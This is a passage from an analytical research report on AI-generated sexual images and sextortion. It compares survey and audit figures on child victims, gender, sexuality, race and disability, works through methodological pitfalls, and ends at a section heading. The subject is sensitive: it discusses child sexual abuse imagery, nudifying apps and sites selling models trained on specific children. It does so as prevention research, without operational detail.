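The self-harm rate was 28% among LGBTQ+ victims and 10% among other victims. It was 10% for male victims and 11% for female victims, both below the overall 15%, so it must have been much higher among the remaining victims. There were only about 19 of them, most of whom were transgender or non-binary, so their exact rate is unreliable. Still, comparing only boys and girls would have missed the group that appears to be in the most danger. The survey did not include similar young people who were not victims, so it cannot show how much of the self-harm would have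 happened anyway.

### How often the image is synthetic

Estimates of how much sextortion involves fake images range from 2% to 41%, largely because the sources measure different things. In Australia, Wolbers and colleagues found that 41.4% of victims said the material had been digitally manipulated. Thorn found that 13% of victims said the extortionist had used AI to make a deepfake nude of them. Digital manipulation includes edits made without AI, so the question Wolbers and colleagues asked should produce a higher figure.

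The two surveys' results are closer as shares of all respondents. Thorn's 13% of victims is 3.1% of the young people it surveyed, and the Australian survey's 41.4% is 4.7%. Thorn found more than twice as much sextortion overall, so a similar rate of cases involving fakes makes up a smaller share of its victims. Some of the agreement may be coincidence, since the surveys differed in wording, age group and country.

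A further 23% of victims in Thorn's study said the extortionist had used a picture of someone else and claimed it showed them. A 13-year-old girl described a school bully who did this with a nude photograph. Some victims in the Australian survey may have counted such pictures as manipulated, although nobody had altered them.

The FBI's figure is the lowest, with 1,764 of 89,129 extortion complaints (2%) mentioning AI. The 89,129 complaints include extortion with no sexual element. Complainants may also fail to realise that an image is synthetic, or may mention AI for another reason, such as a chatbot that wrote the offender's messages. The 2% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of sexual images that were fake. The Revenge Porn Helpline recorded only 63 reports of synthetic images in 2025, but these concerned sharing rather than threats.

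Mortimer attributes the helpline's low number partly to victims who never learn about the fakes. Sextortion victims know about the threat, but often cannot tell whether the image exists or how it was made.

Neither survey of young people found that males were threatened with fakes more often than females. In Thorn's survey, 14% of both male and female victims reported a deepfake, which amounts to about 2.8% of all males and 3.6% of all females. The Australian figures for manipulated material are 3.8% for males and 5.3% for females. If adults resemble adolescents, extortion is therefore a weaker explanation for the high number of men who report AI-generated image abuse in the 2026 adult survey. Adults may differ, since the gangs the helpline describes target adult men. The evidence from adolescents also conflicts, because ICMEC Australia found that boys were more likely than girls to be targeted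 when online sexual abuse involved AI.

Helplines could settle some of this by recording whether each victim had seen an image, whether it was genuine and what the extortionist wanted. They could publish the results separately for men, women and other clients. Cases where the victim has seen no image would need their own category, because even an investigator may be unable to tell a bluff from a threat to release a real file.

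## Synthetic sexual images of children

In 2025, girls appeared in 97% of the AI-generated child abuse images identified by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes such material. Yet surveys do not show that teenage girls are more likely than teenage boys to be victims. The evidence on adults conflicts in a similar way, but much of the conflict here has a simpler explanation. The surveys cover teenagers, whose classmates may have made the fakes, while the IWF's images probably come mostly from adult offenders and often show children too young for the surveys.

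### From 11,000 interviews to 1.2 million children

According to UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026), at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries said that someone had turned pictures of them into sexual deepfakes in the past year. In some countries the rate reached one in 25 children. The figures come from Disrupting Harm, a project that UNICEF runs with INTERPOL and ECPAT International, a network of organisations working against child sexual exploitation.

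In each country, interviewers visited a random sample of private households and questioned roughly 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17, along with a parent of each. The children entered their answers to the sexual questions on a tablet themselves. UNICEF Innocenti's *Through Children's Eyes* (2026) gives the item as "Someone used Artificial Intelligence to create fake sexual images or videos of me". Children chose one of five answers from "never" to "very often", and the researchers counted every answer except "never" as a yes.

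The researchers estimated national totals by multiplying the rate in each sample by the estimated number of children who use the internet. ECPAT, INTERPOL and UNICEF's *Disrupting Harm in Pakistan* (2026) describes a sample of 1,012 children, of whom about 12 (1.2%) reported a fake sexual image of themselves. The published figures imply that Pakistan has about 24 million internet users of that age, so each child in the sample represents roughly 24,000 children, and the 12 reports lead to an estimate of 280,000 victims. In Montenegro, about four reports led to an estimate of 195 victims.

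| Country | Reported an AI fake | Estimated children | Incidents of other online abuse the child told nobody about |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Macedonia | 4.3% | 5,277 | 12% |
| Dominican Republic | 4.1% | 47,364 | 44% |
| Brazil | 3.0% | 501,666 | 43% |
| Colombia | 2.2% | 95,968 | 47% |
| Mexico | 1.4% | 179,625 | 49% |
| Pakistan | 1.2% | 280,468 | 71% |
| Armenia | 0.6% | 1,195 | 60% |
| Serbia | 0.6% | 2,254 | 43% |
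| Montenegro | 0.4% | 195 | 59% |

The estimates for these nine countries add up to 1.11 million children. Arab News' *UNICEF warns of rise in sexual deepfakes of children* lists Morocco and Tunisia as the other two countries, which presumably account for the rest. Brazil and Pakistan make up 70% of the nine-country total, mainly because they have so many children online. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 0.9 to 1.4 million for that total. The true range is wider because the researchers sampled households in clusters, and neighbours tend to resemble each other.

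The differences between countries may reflect children's willingness to disclose abuse as well as their risk of it. In Pakistan, Armenia and Montenegro, children had told nobody about most incidents of other online abuse, and few reported a fake. In North Macedonia, children had disclosed 88% of such incidents to someone, and the rate for fakes was the highest. Serbia doesn't fit this pattern, and nine countries are too few to establish it. However, UNICEF Innocenti also warns against ranking countries by their rates.

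In six of the nine countries, more children said that someone had made an AI fake of them than said that someone had shared a sexual image of them without permission. The totals were 1.11 million and 0.80 million. The difference is plausible because a fake requires only an ordinary photograph. The gap is widest in Pakistan (280,000 against 28,000), but the smaller figure there is based on about one child's answer.

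UNICEF Innocenti's country figures for AI fakes do not separate boys from girls. A comparison within one country, based on 12 children or even four, would be too imprecise to be useful. Together, the nine samples contain roughly 180 children who reported a fake, enough to detect a 60% to 40% split between boys and girls. In Pakistan, the rates across all the forms of online sexual abuse measured were 6% for boys and 7% for girls, a difference that could be due to chance.

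### Teenagers in the United States and Australia

Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) found that 6% of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 said someone had made a deepfake nude of them. This rate is not comparable with UNICEF's because Thorn set no time limit and included suggestive images as well as explicit ones. The highest rates, 10% each, were among younger teenage boys and young adult women. The sex at greater risk may therefore depend on age, though each group contained few victims. Boys and men were also nine percentage points more likely than girls and women to have heard of deepfake nudes, so they may have been more likely to recognise one.

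In the UK, Internet Matters reports that teenage boys are twice as likely as teenage girls to have had "experience" with a nude deepfake. "Experience" covers more than appearing in one, so the figure does not show which sex is depicted more often.

The Australian study funded by ICMEC Australia provides the most detailed comparison. In March and April 2026, Cubitt and colleagues asked Australians aged 16 to 18 about two experiences before the age of 18. One was someone sharing a sexual image of them without consent, and the other was an adult asking them online for sexual talk or images. The researchers then asked those who said yes whether AI had played any part. Multiplying the two published percentages gives the rate among all boys and all girls:

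| | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|
| Someone shared a sexual image of them | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| Proportion of these victims who said AI was involved | 37.5% | 19.7% |
| **AI-related image sharing, as a share of everyone** | **1.9%** | **1.5%** |
| An adult made a sexual request | 7.8% | 14.6% |
| Proportion of these victims who said AI was involved | 19.8% | 3.2% |
| **AI-related requests, as a share of everyone** | **1.5%** | **0.5%** |

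The study's finding that AI-related abuse disproportionately targeted boys is based on shares of victims, not of all respondents. Among all respondents, about 18 boys and 13 girls reported AI-related image sharing, a gap that chance could easily produce. The gap is larger for requests from adults, but there AI might have been used to write messages or disguise a voice rather than to make images. The study therefore gives little reason to think that boys appear in synthetic images more often than girls. This resolves most of the apparent conflict with Wolbers and colleagues, who found that slightly more girls than boys had faced sextortion with manipulated material.

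The Australian rates for AI are probably too low, since the researchers counted "I don't know" as no AI involvement and asked only about images that someone had shared. The sample may also be unusual, because fewer than one in 20 people invited ended up in it. The study has its own "one in 25" figure, which is easy to confuse with UNICEF's. The study's figure includes respondents who weren't victims themselves but had a friend who was, and it covers requests from adults as well as images.

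In Thorn's survey, 57% of those depicted in a deepfake nude had sought help offline, for example from a parent, a friend, their school or the police. Teenagers seem to overestimate how readily they would talk to their parents. Among teenagers who had never been victims, 72% expected to tell a parent or trusted adult, but only 48% of teenage victims had told a parent or trusted relative.

In Australia, about 65% of victims of online abuse, with or without AI, had told another person. Among those who had, girls were more likely than boys to tell a parent (61% vs. 34%), and boys were more likely to tell a friend (77% vs. 45%). More victims had confided in an AI chatbot (19%) than in an authority such as a teacher or the police (13%). The number who told only a chatbot is unclear because one of the study's figures implies about 28 people and another about three.

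### The images analysts find

The IWF identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to its *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026). The IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026) reports that the number of videos rose from 13 to 3,440, so the number of still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,600. Analysts placed 65% of the videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 23% of the images.

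Still images have since increased again. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) describes reports to Report Remove, a service for children who want images of themselves taken down. Children made 420 reports involving suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. The IWF also found more AI-generated images in those six months than in the whole previous year, and girls again appeared most often.

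The 97% figure for girls comes from IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* and covers the still images from 2025. Across abuse images of all kinds, girls made up 76% of the children, according to IWF's *Violence Against Women & Girls VAWG*. Boys are about one in four of the children in abuse images overall, but about one in 33 in AI-generated ones. Offenders may want AI images of girls more often, or their tools may produce girls more easily. The IWF also notes that some creators generate large sets of images of the same child, so a few prolific offenders could have a large effect on the percentage.

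About 44% of the AI-generated images show children who appear to be seven to ten years old. In other abuse images, the largest group is aged 11 to 13. The IWF suggests that image generators may struggle to reproduce the physical signs of early puberty. If so, the ages in the images partly reflect what the software can produce, although analysts see offenders requesting images of children of every age.

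### Does the adult conflict appear among children?

If 97% of the images show girls, there are about 32 images of girls for every image of a boy. Given the Australian victimization rates of 1.5% for girls and 1.9% for boys, the average female victim would have to appear in 41 times as many images as the average male victim. For adults, the equivalent figure based on requests to the Hugging Face demos was 51.

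The multiple of 41 combines two different populations, however. The Australian respondents were 16 to 18 and described their whole childhoods, but few people would know about, or remember, a fake that a stranger made when they were eight. Teenagers' reports are better compared with the images that young people make. In Thorn's survey, 24 respondents admitted making a deepfake nude of someone else, and 74% of them said they had made images of females. If each had made one image, there would be 2.8 images of females for every image of a male, and the required multiple would fall from 41 to about 3.6. Repeated targeting, or victims not knowing about the images, could easily account for a difference of that size. The 3.6 is a rough guide, because it rests on only 24 makers and many of them had depicted adults.

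Another gap has little to do with AI. Girls are 76% of the children in all the abuse images that the IWF assesses, but they make only 28% of the Report Remove reports in which analysts confirm criminal imagery. The ratio of girls to boys is about eight times higher in the images than in the reports, probably in part because many boys seek help with financial sextortion. A service that used its own caseload to decide whom to protect would underestimate how many of the children in the images are girls.

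### Classmates and adult offenders

A young woman in Montenegro told UNICEF Innocenti's researchers that during a school break she received a picture from a fake Instagram profile, showing her head on another person's body. In a case like this, the victim finds out quickly and may see the person who made the picture every day. The audience may be small, but it includes the people whose opinions matter most to her.

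The 24 young people in Thorn's sample who had made such images used tools that were easy to find. About 70% had downloaded an app from an app store, and 71% had learned about the tools through social media. One 14-year-old boy made an image to get revenge for bullying, while a 15-year-old was curious to see what the picture would look like. About 30% had shared an image with other pupils at their school.

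App stores and social media companies can therefore prevent some of these cases by removing nudifying tools and their advertisements. Schools need a plan for supporting the victim and stopping the image from spreading. They should also look for other victims, because abuse seems to cluster among friends. In the ICMEC Australia study, about 30% of respondents whose friend had experienced AI-related abuse had experienced it themselves, compared with roughly 2% of all respondents. Some of this clustering may be due to careless answers.

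Dawn's *Unicef says children’s photos are being manipulated and sexualised through AI tools* reports UNICEF's view that warning children about sharing sexual images is no longer enough, because someone can fabricate them. Education now also has to reach people who might make such images. Digital Watch's *WS #70 Combating Sexual Deepfakes Safeguarding Teens Globally* reports that some young people treat deepfakes as harmless fun, and that the South Korean government responded with guidebooks for different age groups. But 84% of Thorn's respondents already believed that deepfake nudes harm the person shown, so telling pupils this may not achieve much by itself.

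Adults who produce abuse material often work differently. The IWF found subscription sites that offered customers a choice of models, each trained to produce images of a particular child. Some models were clearly based on known victims of sexual abuse. A survivor may therefore appear in new images made by strangers years after the abuse ended, and schools can do nothing about this. The IWF adds realistic AI images to the same blocking lists as photographs, including a list of digital fingerprints that companies use to recognise copies. These lists can limit circulation, but stopping production requires police investigations, action against the sites that sell the models, and efforts by developers to keep abuse imagery out of training data.

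Criminal law applies to both groups, but not always sensibly. ECPAT, INTERPOL and UNICEF note that Pakistan's definition of child abuse material does not explicitly cover AI-generated images. Yet a child as young as ten could face prosecution for making a sexual picture of themselves.

Nobody knows how many of the children in UNICEF's 1.2 million were victims of classmates, because the project's data on perpetrators cover seven other forms of online abuse. In the nine countries surveyed most recently, other children were responsible for 27% of those incidents and adults for 34%, with the perpetrator's age unknown in most of the rest. Many of the adults may also have known the child. Dividing perpetrators into classmates and strangers would leave out people such as relatives with access to family photographs.

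### Children the surveys miss

Surveys of young people, like surveys of adults, miss victims who never find out about an image. Of the young people who told Thorn they had made such images, 27% had never shared them. If none of their victims found out and all the other makers' victims did, the true share of Thorn's respondents who were victims would be about 8.2% instead of 6%. Images that adults make for private use would raise it further.

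UNICEF's household surveys also leave out children who had not used the internet in the previous three months. A synthetic sexual image can be made of a child who has never been online, using a school photograph or a relative's social media post, so this exclusion makes more sense for measuring unwanted messages. Children in institutions or living on the street are missing too, because interviewers visited only private households. Safe Online's *Disrupting Harm in Mexico* (2026) reports a response rate of 27%, which was low mainly because interviewers could not establish whether many households had an eligible child. The researchers also excluded some municipalities for security reasons, and children's risks may be different there.

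Boys are harder to reach in interviews than in questionnaires. All 20 young people interviewed in Mexico were female, despite repeated attempts to recruit males. The project interviewed about 90 female and ten male victims across eight countries. The detailed accounts of how this abuse happens are therefore mostly about girls, even though boys also report it in the surveys.

All of these surveys exclude the youngest children. UNICEF's starts at age 12, Thorn's at 13 and the Australian study at 16. The IWF most often sees children aged seven to ten in AI-generated images, and images of children aged three to six rose by 31% in 2025. Surveying parents would identify few of these victims, since a parent is unlikely to know that a stranger has used a family photograph. Investigators could learn more by recording how many different children appear in the images and how many of them are real.

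## Sexuality, race, disability and combined identities

Surveys have repeatedly found more image-based abuse among LGBTQ+ people, disabled people and some racial minorities than among everyone else. Few of these surveys covered AI, and most predate the current tools, so they are weak evidence of who appears in synthetic images.

The main source on AI-generated images is the 2026 survey that Henry led in Australia, Britain and the United States. The Queenslander reports that abuse involving these images was more common among people with disabilities and people from "culturally and linguistically diverse" backgrounds, an Australian category usually based on birthplace, language and ancestry rather than race. The newspaper gives no rates for either group and no results by sexuality.

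In *Deepfakes and Digitally Altered Imagery Abuse* (2022), Flynn, Powell and colleagues studied altered images, including those edited by hand, in the United Kingdom, New Zealand and Australia. According to Umbach and colleagues' summary of the findings, disabled people and sexual minorities were more likely than others to report that someone had made such an image of them.

None of the results in the next table separates AI images from other kinds.

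| Survey | Abuse measured | Groups compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten countries | Any image-based abuse | LGBTQ+ and other adults | 38.5% and 20.5% |
| UK, Australia and New Zealand | Image-based abuse | LGB+ and heterosexual people | Odds ratio 1.61 |
| UK, Australia and New Zealand | Image-based abuse | People who need daily assistance and others | Odds ratio 2.63 |
| Australia | Image-based abuse | First Nations people and others | 50% and 22% |
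| Australia | Image-based abuse | People who need daily assistance and others | 56% and 18% |
| United States | Sharing a nude or nearly nude image | Black and white people | 5% and 2% |
| United States | Sextortion | Black or Native American women and white women | About 7 times the risk |

### Sexuality

Age probably explains part of the gap in the ten-country survey, but it can't explain most of it. LGBTQ+ adults tend to be younger, and adults under 35 reported about twice as much abuse as older ones. The published ratio of 1.88 equals 38.5 ÷ 20.5, so it does not appear to adjust for age. If half of the LGBTQ+ respondents were under 35, compared with a quarter of the others, the age difference alone would produce a ratio of only about 1.2.

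Umbach and colleagues suggest other reasons, including discrimination and heavier use of online dating. According to Google Research's profile of the survey's lead author, *Rebecca Umbach*, LGBTQ+ respondents were 2.51 times as likely as others to report threatening someone with an intimate image. They were also about twice as likely to report receiving a threat. Careless answers may also contribute, since they could raise both figures.

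*A multi-country study of image-based sexual abuse*, by Powell, Scott and colleagues, adjusted its three-country survey results for age, online dating, sharing one's own sexual pictures and having abused others. If gay men face a higher risk partly because more of them use dating apps, adjusting for online dating removes part of the difference. The odds ratio of 1.61 therefore compares LGB+ people only with heterosexual people of the same age and with similar habits.

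The odds ratios probably also describe a more severe kind of victimisation than the paper states. Powell and colleagues present them as predictors of any image-based abuse, which 37.7% of respondents had experienced. But their model correctly classified 98.1% of non-victims, 56.1% of victims and 92.1% of all respondents, which is possible only if about 14% of the sample were victims. That matches the 862 people (14.1%) who had experienced all three forms of abuse in the survey: taking, sharing and threats. If 12% of the comparison group had experienced all three, the odds ratio of 1.61 would mean a rate ratio of about 1.5, and the odds ratio of 2.63 for people who need assistance would mean a rate ratio of about 2.2.

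### Disability

Powell and colleagues asked whether respondents needed help with everyday movement or communication. This leaves out many disabled people, such as someone with severe depression, yet 22.2% of the sample said yes, compared with the 14% to 18% in the census figures for disability that the researchers quote. Either the panel attracted unusually many people who need help, or some respondents misread the question or answered carelessly.

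Careless survey answers can create a large false gap between a small group and everyone else. Suppose that 5% of 10,000 respondents need assistance, that 10% have experienced abuse whether or not they need assistance, and that 200 of them tick yes to everything. The survey records 690 people who need assistance, of whom 249 (36%) report abuse. Among the rest, the rate is 10%. The apparent ratio is 3.6, although the true risks are equal.

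A higher risk is still plausible, though its size is uncertain. A partner who helps someone wash and dress has many chances to take pictures, and the person who relies on that help may find it hard to leave or complain. This explanation applies more to images taken with a camera than to those made with nudifying tools.

### Race and Indigenous status

SBS's *Indigenous people most common target of revenge porn* describes a survey of more than 4,200 Australians, apparently the one that produced the 50% and 22% in the table. Those figures are rates of victimisation, but the headline reads as a claim about shares of victims. If Indigenous people made up 3% of the population, they would be about 7% of victims at those rates. The gap between the two rates is too wide to be due to chance. If 3% of the sample, or about 130 people, were Indigenous, the 50% would have a margin of error of around nine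 percentage points.

The American result on sextortion is less secure because it must rest on few victims. Taylor & Francis' *Landmark research shows increase in online sex blackmailing during pandemic* describes a survey of 2,006 adults, in which 2.3% of women and 4.5% of men had experienced sextortion since the pandemic began. The release gives no group sizes, but rough estimates are possible. If half the sample were women, about 23 of them were victims. If the sample also mirrored the US population, it included about 130 Black women and ten Native American women. At seven times the risk of white women, about 11 of the Black women and one of the Native American women would have been victims. The 95% interval for Black women would run from roughly three to 16 times the risk of white women, so their higher risk would be fairly secure. The figure for Native American women would depend on one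 person, unless the researchers had recruited extra respondents from that group.

In the three-country survey, race was associated with abuse before adjustment but did not improve the model afterwards. Powell and colleagues had to combine all 1,611 Indigenous, Black, Asian and other minority respondents into one category, so a high risk in one group could have cancelled out a low risk in another. Adjusting for dating and picture-sharing could also have hidden part of a real difference.

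Experiments can study the role of race without identifying real victims. Eaton, Scott and colleagues (2025) showed digitally generated images to 1,925 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, varying the race and gender of the supposed deepfake victim to test how these affect judgements of blame and harm. This design can reveal prejudice against victims, but it cannot show how many victims belong to each group.

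### Why separate effects are not enough

Intersectional measurement means directly estimating the risk to a combined group, such as Black women or disabled gay men. Knowing the risk to women and the risk to a minority is not enough to work out the risk to minority women. The table shows an invented town with 4,000 women and 4,000 men in the majority, and 1,000 of each in a minority. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for one version of the town and the second is for another.

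| | Women | Men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 9% or 15% | 9% or 3% | 9% |
| Majority | 5.25% or 3.75% | 2.75% or 4.25% | 4% |
| Everyone | 6% | 4% | 5% |

A report that gave results separately for gender and race would be identical in both versions. In the first, minority women and men face the same risk. In the second, minority women face five times the risk of minority men, while majority women face slightly less risk than majority men. The separate results are consistent with any rate for minority women between 0% and 18%.

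Analysts often fill the gap with an assumption. Women's risk in the town is 1.2 times the average and the minority's is 1.8 times, so multiplying gives minority women a risk of 10.8%. Adding the two excesses to the 5% average gives 10%. Neither figure matches minority women's risk in either version of the town. The choice between adding and multiplying also affects whether a combined identity appears to have a special effect. If the rates are 2% for majority men, 4% for majority women and 4% for minority men, the expected rate for minority women is 6% by adding and 8% by multiplying. A true rate of 7% would be higher than expected under the adding rule but lower than expected under the multiplying rule.

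The American sextortion survey may contain a real example. If white women's rate was about 1.25%, as the reconstruction above implies, Black women's was nearly 9%, about twice the average for men. A service that set priorities by gender alone would still put men first, because their overall risk was twice women's.

Results on sexuality and gender conflict. In the ten-country survey, 39.8% of LGBTQ+ women and 38.5% of LGBTQ+ men reported abuse. The interval around the ratio of women's rate to men's runs from 0.85 to 1.26, so a large gender gap within this group is unlikely. However, Umbach and colleagues cite an earlier American survey in which bisexual women reported more abuse than any other group, including gay and bisexual men. Both findings could be right, because the ten-country survey combined lesbian and bisexual women, and a lower rate among lesbian women could have offset a higher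 rate among bisexual women.

Powell and colleagues found no interaction effects, which suggests that multiplying odds ratios worked reasonably well in their data. But if LGB+ people were as likely as others to need assistance, only about 150 respondents were both LGB+ and in need of assistance. With a group that small, they could have detected only large interactions.

### Ninety-three respondents

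Of the 16,693 respondents to the ten-country survey, 93 identified as non-binary. If 7% of non-binary people had experienced some form of abuse, a sample of 93 would include six or seven victims on average, but chance could easily produce anywhere from two to 11, or about 2% to 12% of the sample. That range includes both the 3.8% of women and the 10.2% of men who reported AI-generated abuse in the 2026 survey, so a sample this small could not show whether the rate among non-binary people is closer to that of women or men.

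Larger general surveys are an expensive solution, because halving the margin of error takes four times as many people. A margin of two percentage points would require about 625 non-binary respondents, and researchers would have to question about 112,000 people to find that many at the rate in the ten-country survey. Powell and colleagues had only 27 non-binary and 26 transgender respondents and left them out of the analysis. This is better than publishing a meaningless percentage, but readers may assume from the missing results that these groups are not harmed.

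Oversampling means recruiting more people from a small group than a random sample would contain. In a survey of 2,000 people, a group that makes up 3% of the population would have 60 members, and an estimate of 7% would have a margin of error of about 6.5 points. Recruiting another 440 members, for a total of 500, would reduce the margin to 2.2 points. When calculating the overall rate, the researchers would count each of the 500 as 0.12 of a person, so that the group still represented 3% of the population. Umbach and colleagues and Powell and colleagues recommend this approach. It works best when a survey company already knows which panel members belong to the group. Recruiting through a support organisation is easier but would bring in too many people who had sought help.

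Pooling surveys by adding Powell and colleagues' 27 non-binary respondents to the 93 in the ten-country survey would reduce the margin of error only from 5.2 points to 4.6. It would also mix different questions, since one survey covered experiences from the age of 16 and the other from 18. Repeating the same survey is more useful. Five rounds of the ten-country survey would provide about 465 non-binary respondents and reduce the margin to 2.3 points, provided that the risk stayed roughly the same between rounds, which it probably would not for AI-generated images.

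Partial pooling is a compromise between treating each group separately and giving every group the same average. In its simplest form:

**estimate = w × group's own rate + (1 − w) × average rate, with w = n ÷ (n + k)**

Here n is the number of respondents in the group, and k depends on how much the true rates differ between groups. If the average is 7% and the true rates typically differ from it by about three percentage points, k is about 72. An observed rate of 12% among 93 people then becomes 9.8%. An observed rate of 30% among ten people (three victims) also becomes 9.8%, because ten people provide much weaker evidence than 93.

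Pulling small groups' estimates towards the overall average prevents a few unusual answers from producing an alarming figure. But it also makes a small group with an exceptional risk look nearly average, and that may be the group researchers hoped to find. For combined groups, analysts often replace the average with a prediction based on the separate effects of each identity. This favours the assumption that combined identities have no special effect, unless the group is large enough for its own data to outweigh the prediction. Publishing the raw counts alongside the estimates lets readers see how much comes from the model.

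### Why image audits seldom report race

An audit can examine hundreds of thousands of images, so sample size is less of an obstacle than in a survey. But race is hard to record, and AI Forensics did not label it in its Grok sample. Racial labels share the weaknesses of gender labels. In addition, racial categories differ between countries, and lighting can change apparent skin tone. Sexuality and many disabilities are not visible in images. European data protection law gives special protection to information about race, health and sexuality, which makes large-scale labelling legally risky.

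Names are also an unreliable guide to background. Shultz's search of EU parliaments used them to guess legislators' migration background, but a woman may have her husband's surname, and a family that immigrated three generations ago may have kept its own. Such mistakes usually make real differences look smaller. Suppose that 10% of legislators have a migration background and that sexual deepfakes target 6% of them and 3% of the others. If the method recognises 60% of those with a migration background and wrongly includes 5% of the rest, the measured rates will be 4.7% and 3.1%, a ratio of 1.5 instead of 2. The small number of cases also makes groups hard to compare. With 138 affected women, a minority that made up 5% of female legislators would have about seven cases if its risk was average.

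For some questions, though, apparent race is the right thing to measure. Someone who picks a stranger's photograph on X can see what she looks like but doesn't know how she identifies. To find out whether such users target Black women more often, an auditor could label apparent race in the original photographs that users asked Grok to edit, then do the same for a random sample of ordinary photographs of women on X. The second sample would supply the missing denominator. If 12% of the women in the abusive requests appeared to be Black, compared with 6% in the ordinary photographs, Black women would be overrepresented by a factor of about two. Some labelling errors would affect both samples and partly cancel out, but the auditor would still have to check the labels by hand for each group.

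## The same abuse can do different damage

Two groups can report abuse at the same rate and still suffer different amounts of harm. The burden formula accounts for this through severity, the factor with the weakest data. Women consistently report worse effects than men in surveys, but none of these surveys establishes how much worse.

### What victims report

In the ten-country survey, 61.4% of victims reported at least one harm, and 33.4% reported harm to their mental health. Umbach and colleagues found that women were 1.69 times as likely as men to report this harm, which implies rates of roughly 42% for women and 25% for men. Women were also 1.55 times as likely to report damage to an intimate relationship, and twice as likely to say that the same person had abused them in other ways.

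*Not Just 'Revenge Pornography'* (Henry, Powell and Flynn, 2017) found that Australian women and men were equally likely to report being victims, but that the abuse more often made women fear for their safety. According to Xinhua, women in the 2026 survey of AI-generated abuse also reported more fear than men, and worse effects on their mental and physical health. Henry worked on all three surveys, so they are not fully independent. But Umbach and colleagues also cite work by other researchers in which women were more likely than men to call the sharing of intimate images extremely harmful.

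Almost 87% of victims in the 2026 survey reported at least one effect on their health, relationships, work or finances. The news reports do not break this figure down by gender, but it limits how large the gap between men and women can be. At the published rates, men made up about 73% of the victims. Even if every female victim reported an effect, at least 82% of the male victims must have done so. Unless many of them answered carelessly, most of these men therefore did not experience the abuse as a harmless joke. The figure does not measure how bad each effect was, so a few sleepless nights may count the same as a lost job.

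The group that suffers most can depend on the type of harm. Umbach and colleagues describe an earlier survey in which white women were more likely than women from racial minorities to report negative feelings or fears about their reputation and safety. Minority women were more likely to report damage to their relationships, and men were more likely than women to say the abuse had led to harassment.

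In the ten-country survey, LGBTQ+ people were more likely to be victims, and LGBTQ+ victims were more likely to say the abuse had affected their physical health (19.7%, compared with 11.7% of other victims). Multiplying these shares by each group's prevalence suggests that about 7.6% of all LGBTQ+ adults and 2.4% of other adults would report such effects, a ratio of 3.2. Severity weights aren't needed to tell which group is worse off on this measure, but they matter when one group has more victims and the other suffers more severe harm, as with men and women in the 2026 survey.

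### How the questions shape the answers

The ten-country survey offered a list of harms but no option for "no impact". Unaffected people could choose "other" and explain, and about 200 of the 3,189 victims did so. Several said that nobody else had seen the image. If other unaffected people ticked a minor harm because nothing else fitted, the 61.4% figure is too high.

The missing "no impact" answer could also have hidden part of the gender gap, since men were more likely to say they didn't mind or found the image funny or flattering. Suppose 25 of every 100 male victims and 42 of every 100 female victims reported damage to their mental health, but five of those men and two of those women would have chosen "no impact" if they could. The corrected rates would be 20% for men and 40% for women, and the ratio of the women's rate to the men's would rise from about 1.7 to 2.

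Men may also play down their distress. One Mexican man said in an anonymous survey that he had done nothing about the abuse "so as not to be seen as weak". People may be franker in such a survey than with friends or the police, though. Concealment would explain the whole gap in mental health only if about 41% of the men who suffered this harm left it out and every woman who suffered it reported it. That share seems too high, but concealment could explain part of the gap.

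Another approach is to give victims and non-victims the same mental health questionnaire. If men understate distress whether or not they are victims, comparing the two groups removes much of the bias. Umbach and colleagues cite two such studies, with conflicting results. In one, psychological wellbeing differed between female victims and other women, but not between male victims and other men. In the other, male victims were more than five times as likely as other men to show general signs of mental illness, but no more likely to show depression or anxiety. Female victims were more than twice as likely as other women to show all three. Neither study proves that the abuse caused these differences, because abusers may target people who are already struggling.

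Another problem is that both Umbach and colleagues and Powell and colleagues asked victims only about their most significant experience. In the ten-country survey, about 62% of victims had experienced at least two types of abuse, so for most of them the question selected one event from several. Suppose events vary evenly in severity from 0 to 10, and each male victim has one event while each female victim has three. The men's events will average 5, and the women's worst events will average 7.5. Women will appear to suffer 1.5 times as much per event, although the events are equally bad on average. An analyst who then multiplies by the number of events will count the repetition twice, making the average woman's total 4.5 times the average man's when it should be three times.

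### Different events or different reactions

Women could report more harm because the same event hurts them more, or because abusers do worse things to them. The ten-country survey offers some evidence for the second explanation. Women were more likely than men to name a current partner as the perpetrator (23.6% vs. 15.2%) and less likely to name a colleague (1.5% vs. 4.4%). A partner who lives with a woman can hurt her in many ways that a colleague can't.

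*Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, by Flynn, Powell and colleagues, provides similar evidence from interviews with 15 victims and ten perpetrators in Australia in June 2024. Women were often the targets, particularly when the perpetrator wanted to harm, control or sexualise someone, according to Monash University's *New report uncovers perpetrator and victim perspectives on sexualised deepfake abuse*. Twenty-five interviews can reveal this pattern but not how common each motive is.

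A difference in motives alone can produce a large difference in average severity. Suppose that a fake made as a joke has a severity of 1 and one made to control someone has a severity of 6, whoever the victim is. If 20% of the fakes of men and 60% of the fakes of women are made to control the victim, the average severity is 2 for men and 4 for women. Giving every fake of a woman twice the weight of a fake of a man would be correct on average but wrong for many individuals. It would understate the harm to a man whose former partner is blackmailing him and overstate the harm to a woman whose friend made a fake for a joke birthday card. Weighting fakes by the kind of event, rather than by the victim's gender, avoids both errors.

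Some differences in harm would remain even if the images were identical. Umbach and colleagues note that people often treat leaked pictures of men as a source of banter, while girls face "slut shaming". A schoolgirl may therefore suffer more than a schoolboy when classmates pass round similar fakes of them. The extra harm to the girl is real even though other people's prejudice causes it, so her severity score should include it.

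Other abuse by the same person is harder to classify. If a man beats his girlfriend and also makes fakes of her, an image model that refuses his request will not stop the beatings. If he uses the fakes to keep her from leaving, refusing might stop them. A developer deciding what a safeguard is worth should count only the harm it would prevent. The twofold gap in other abuse reflects how dangerous women's situations are, but it probably overstates how much more harm each image does to them.

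### The severity ratio that would equalise the burden

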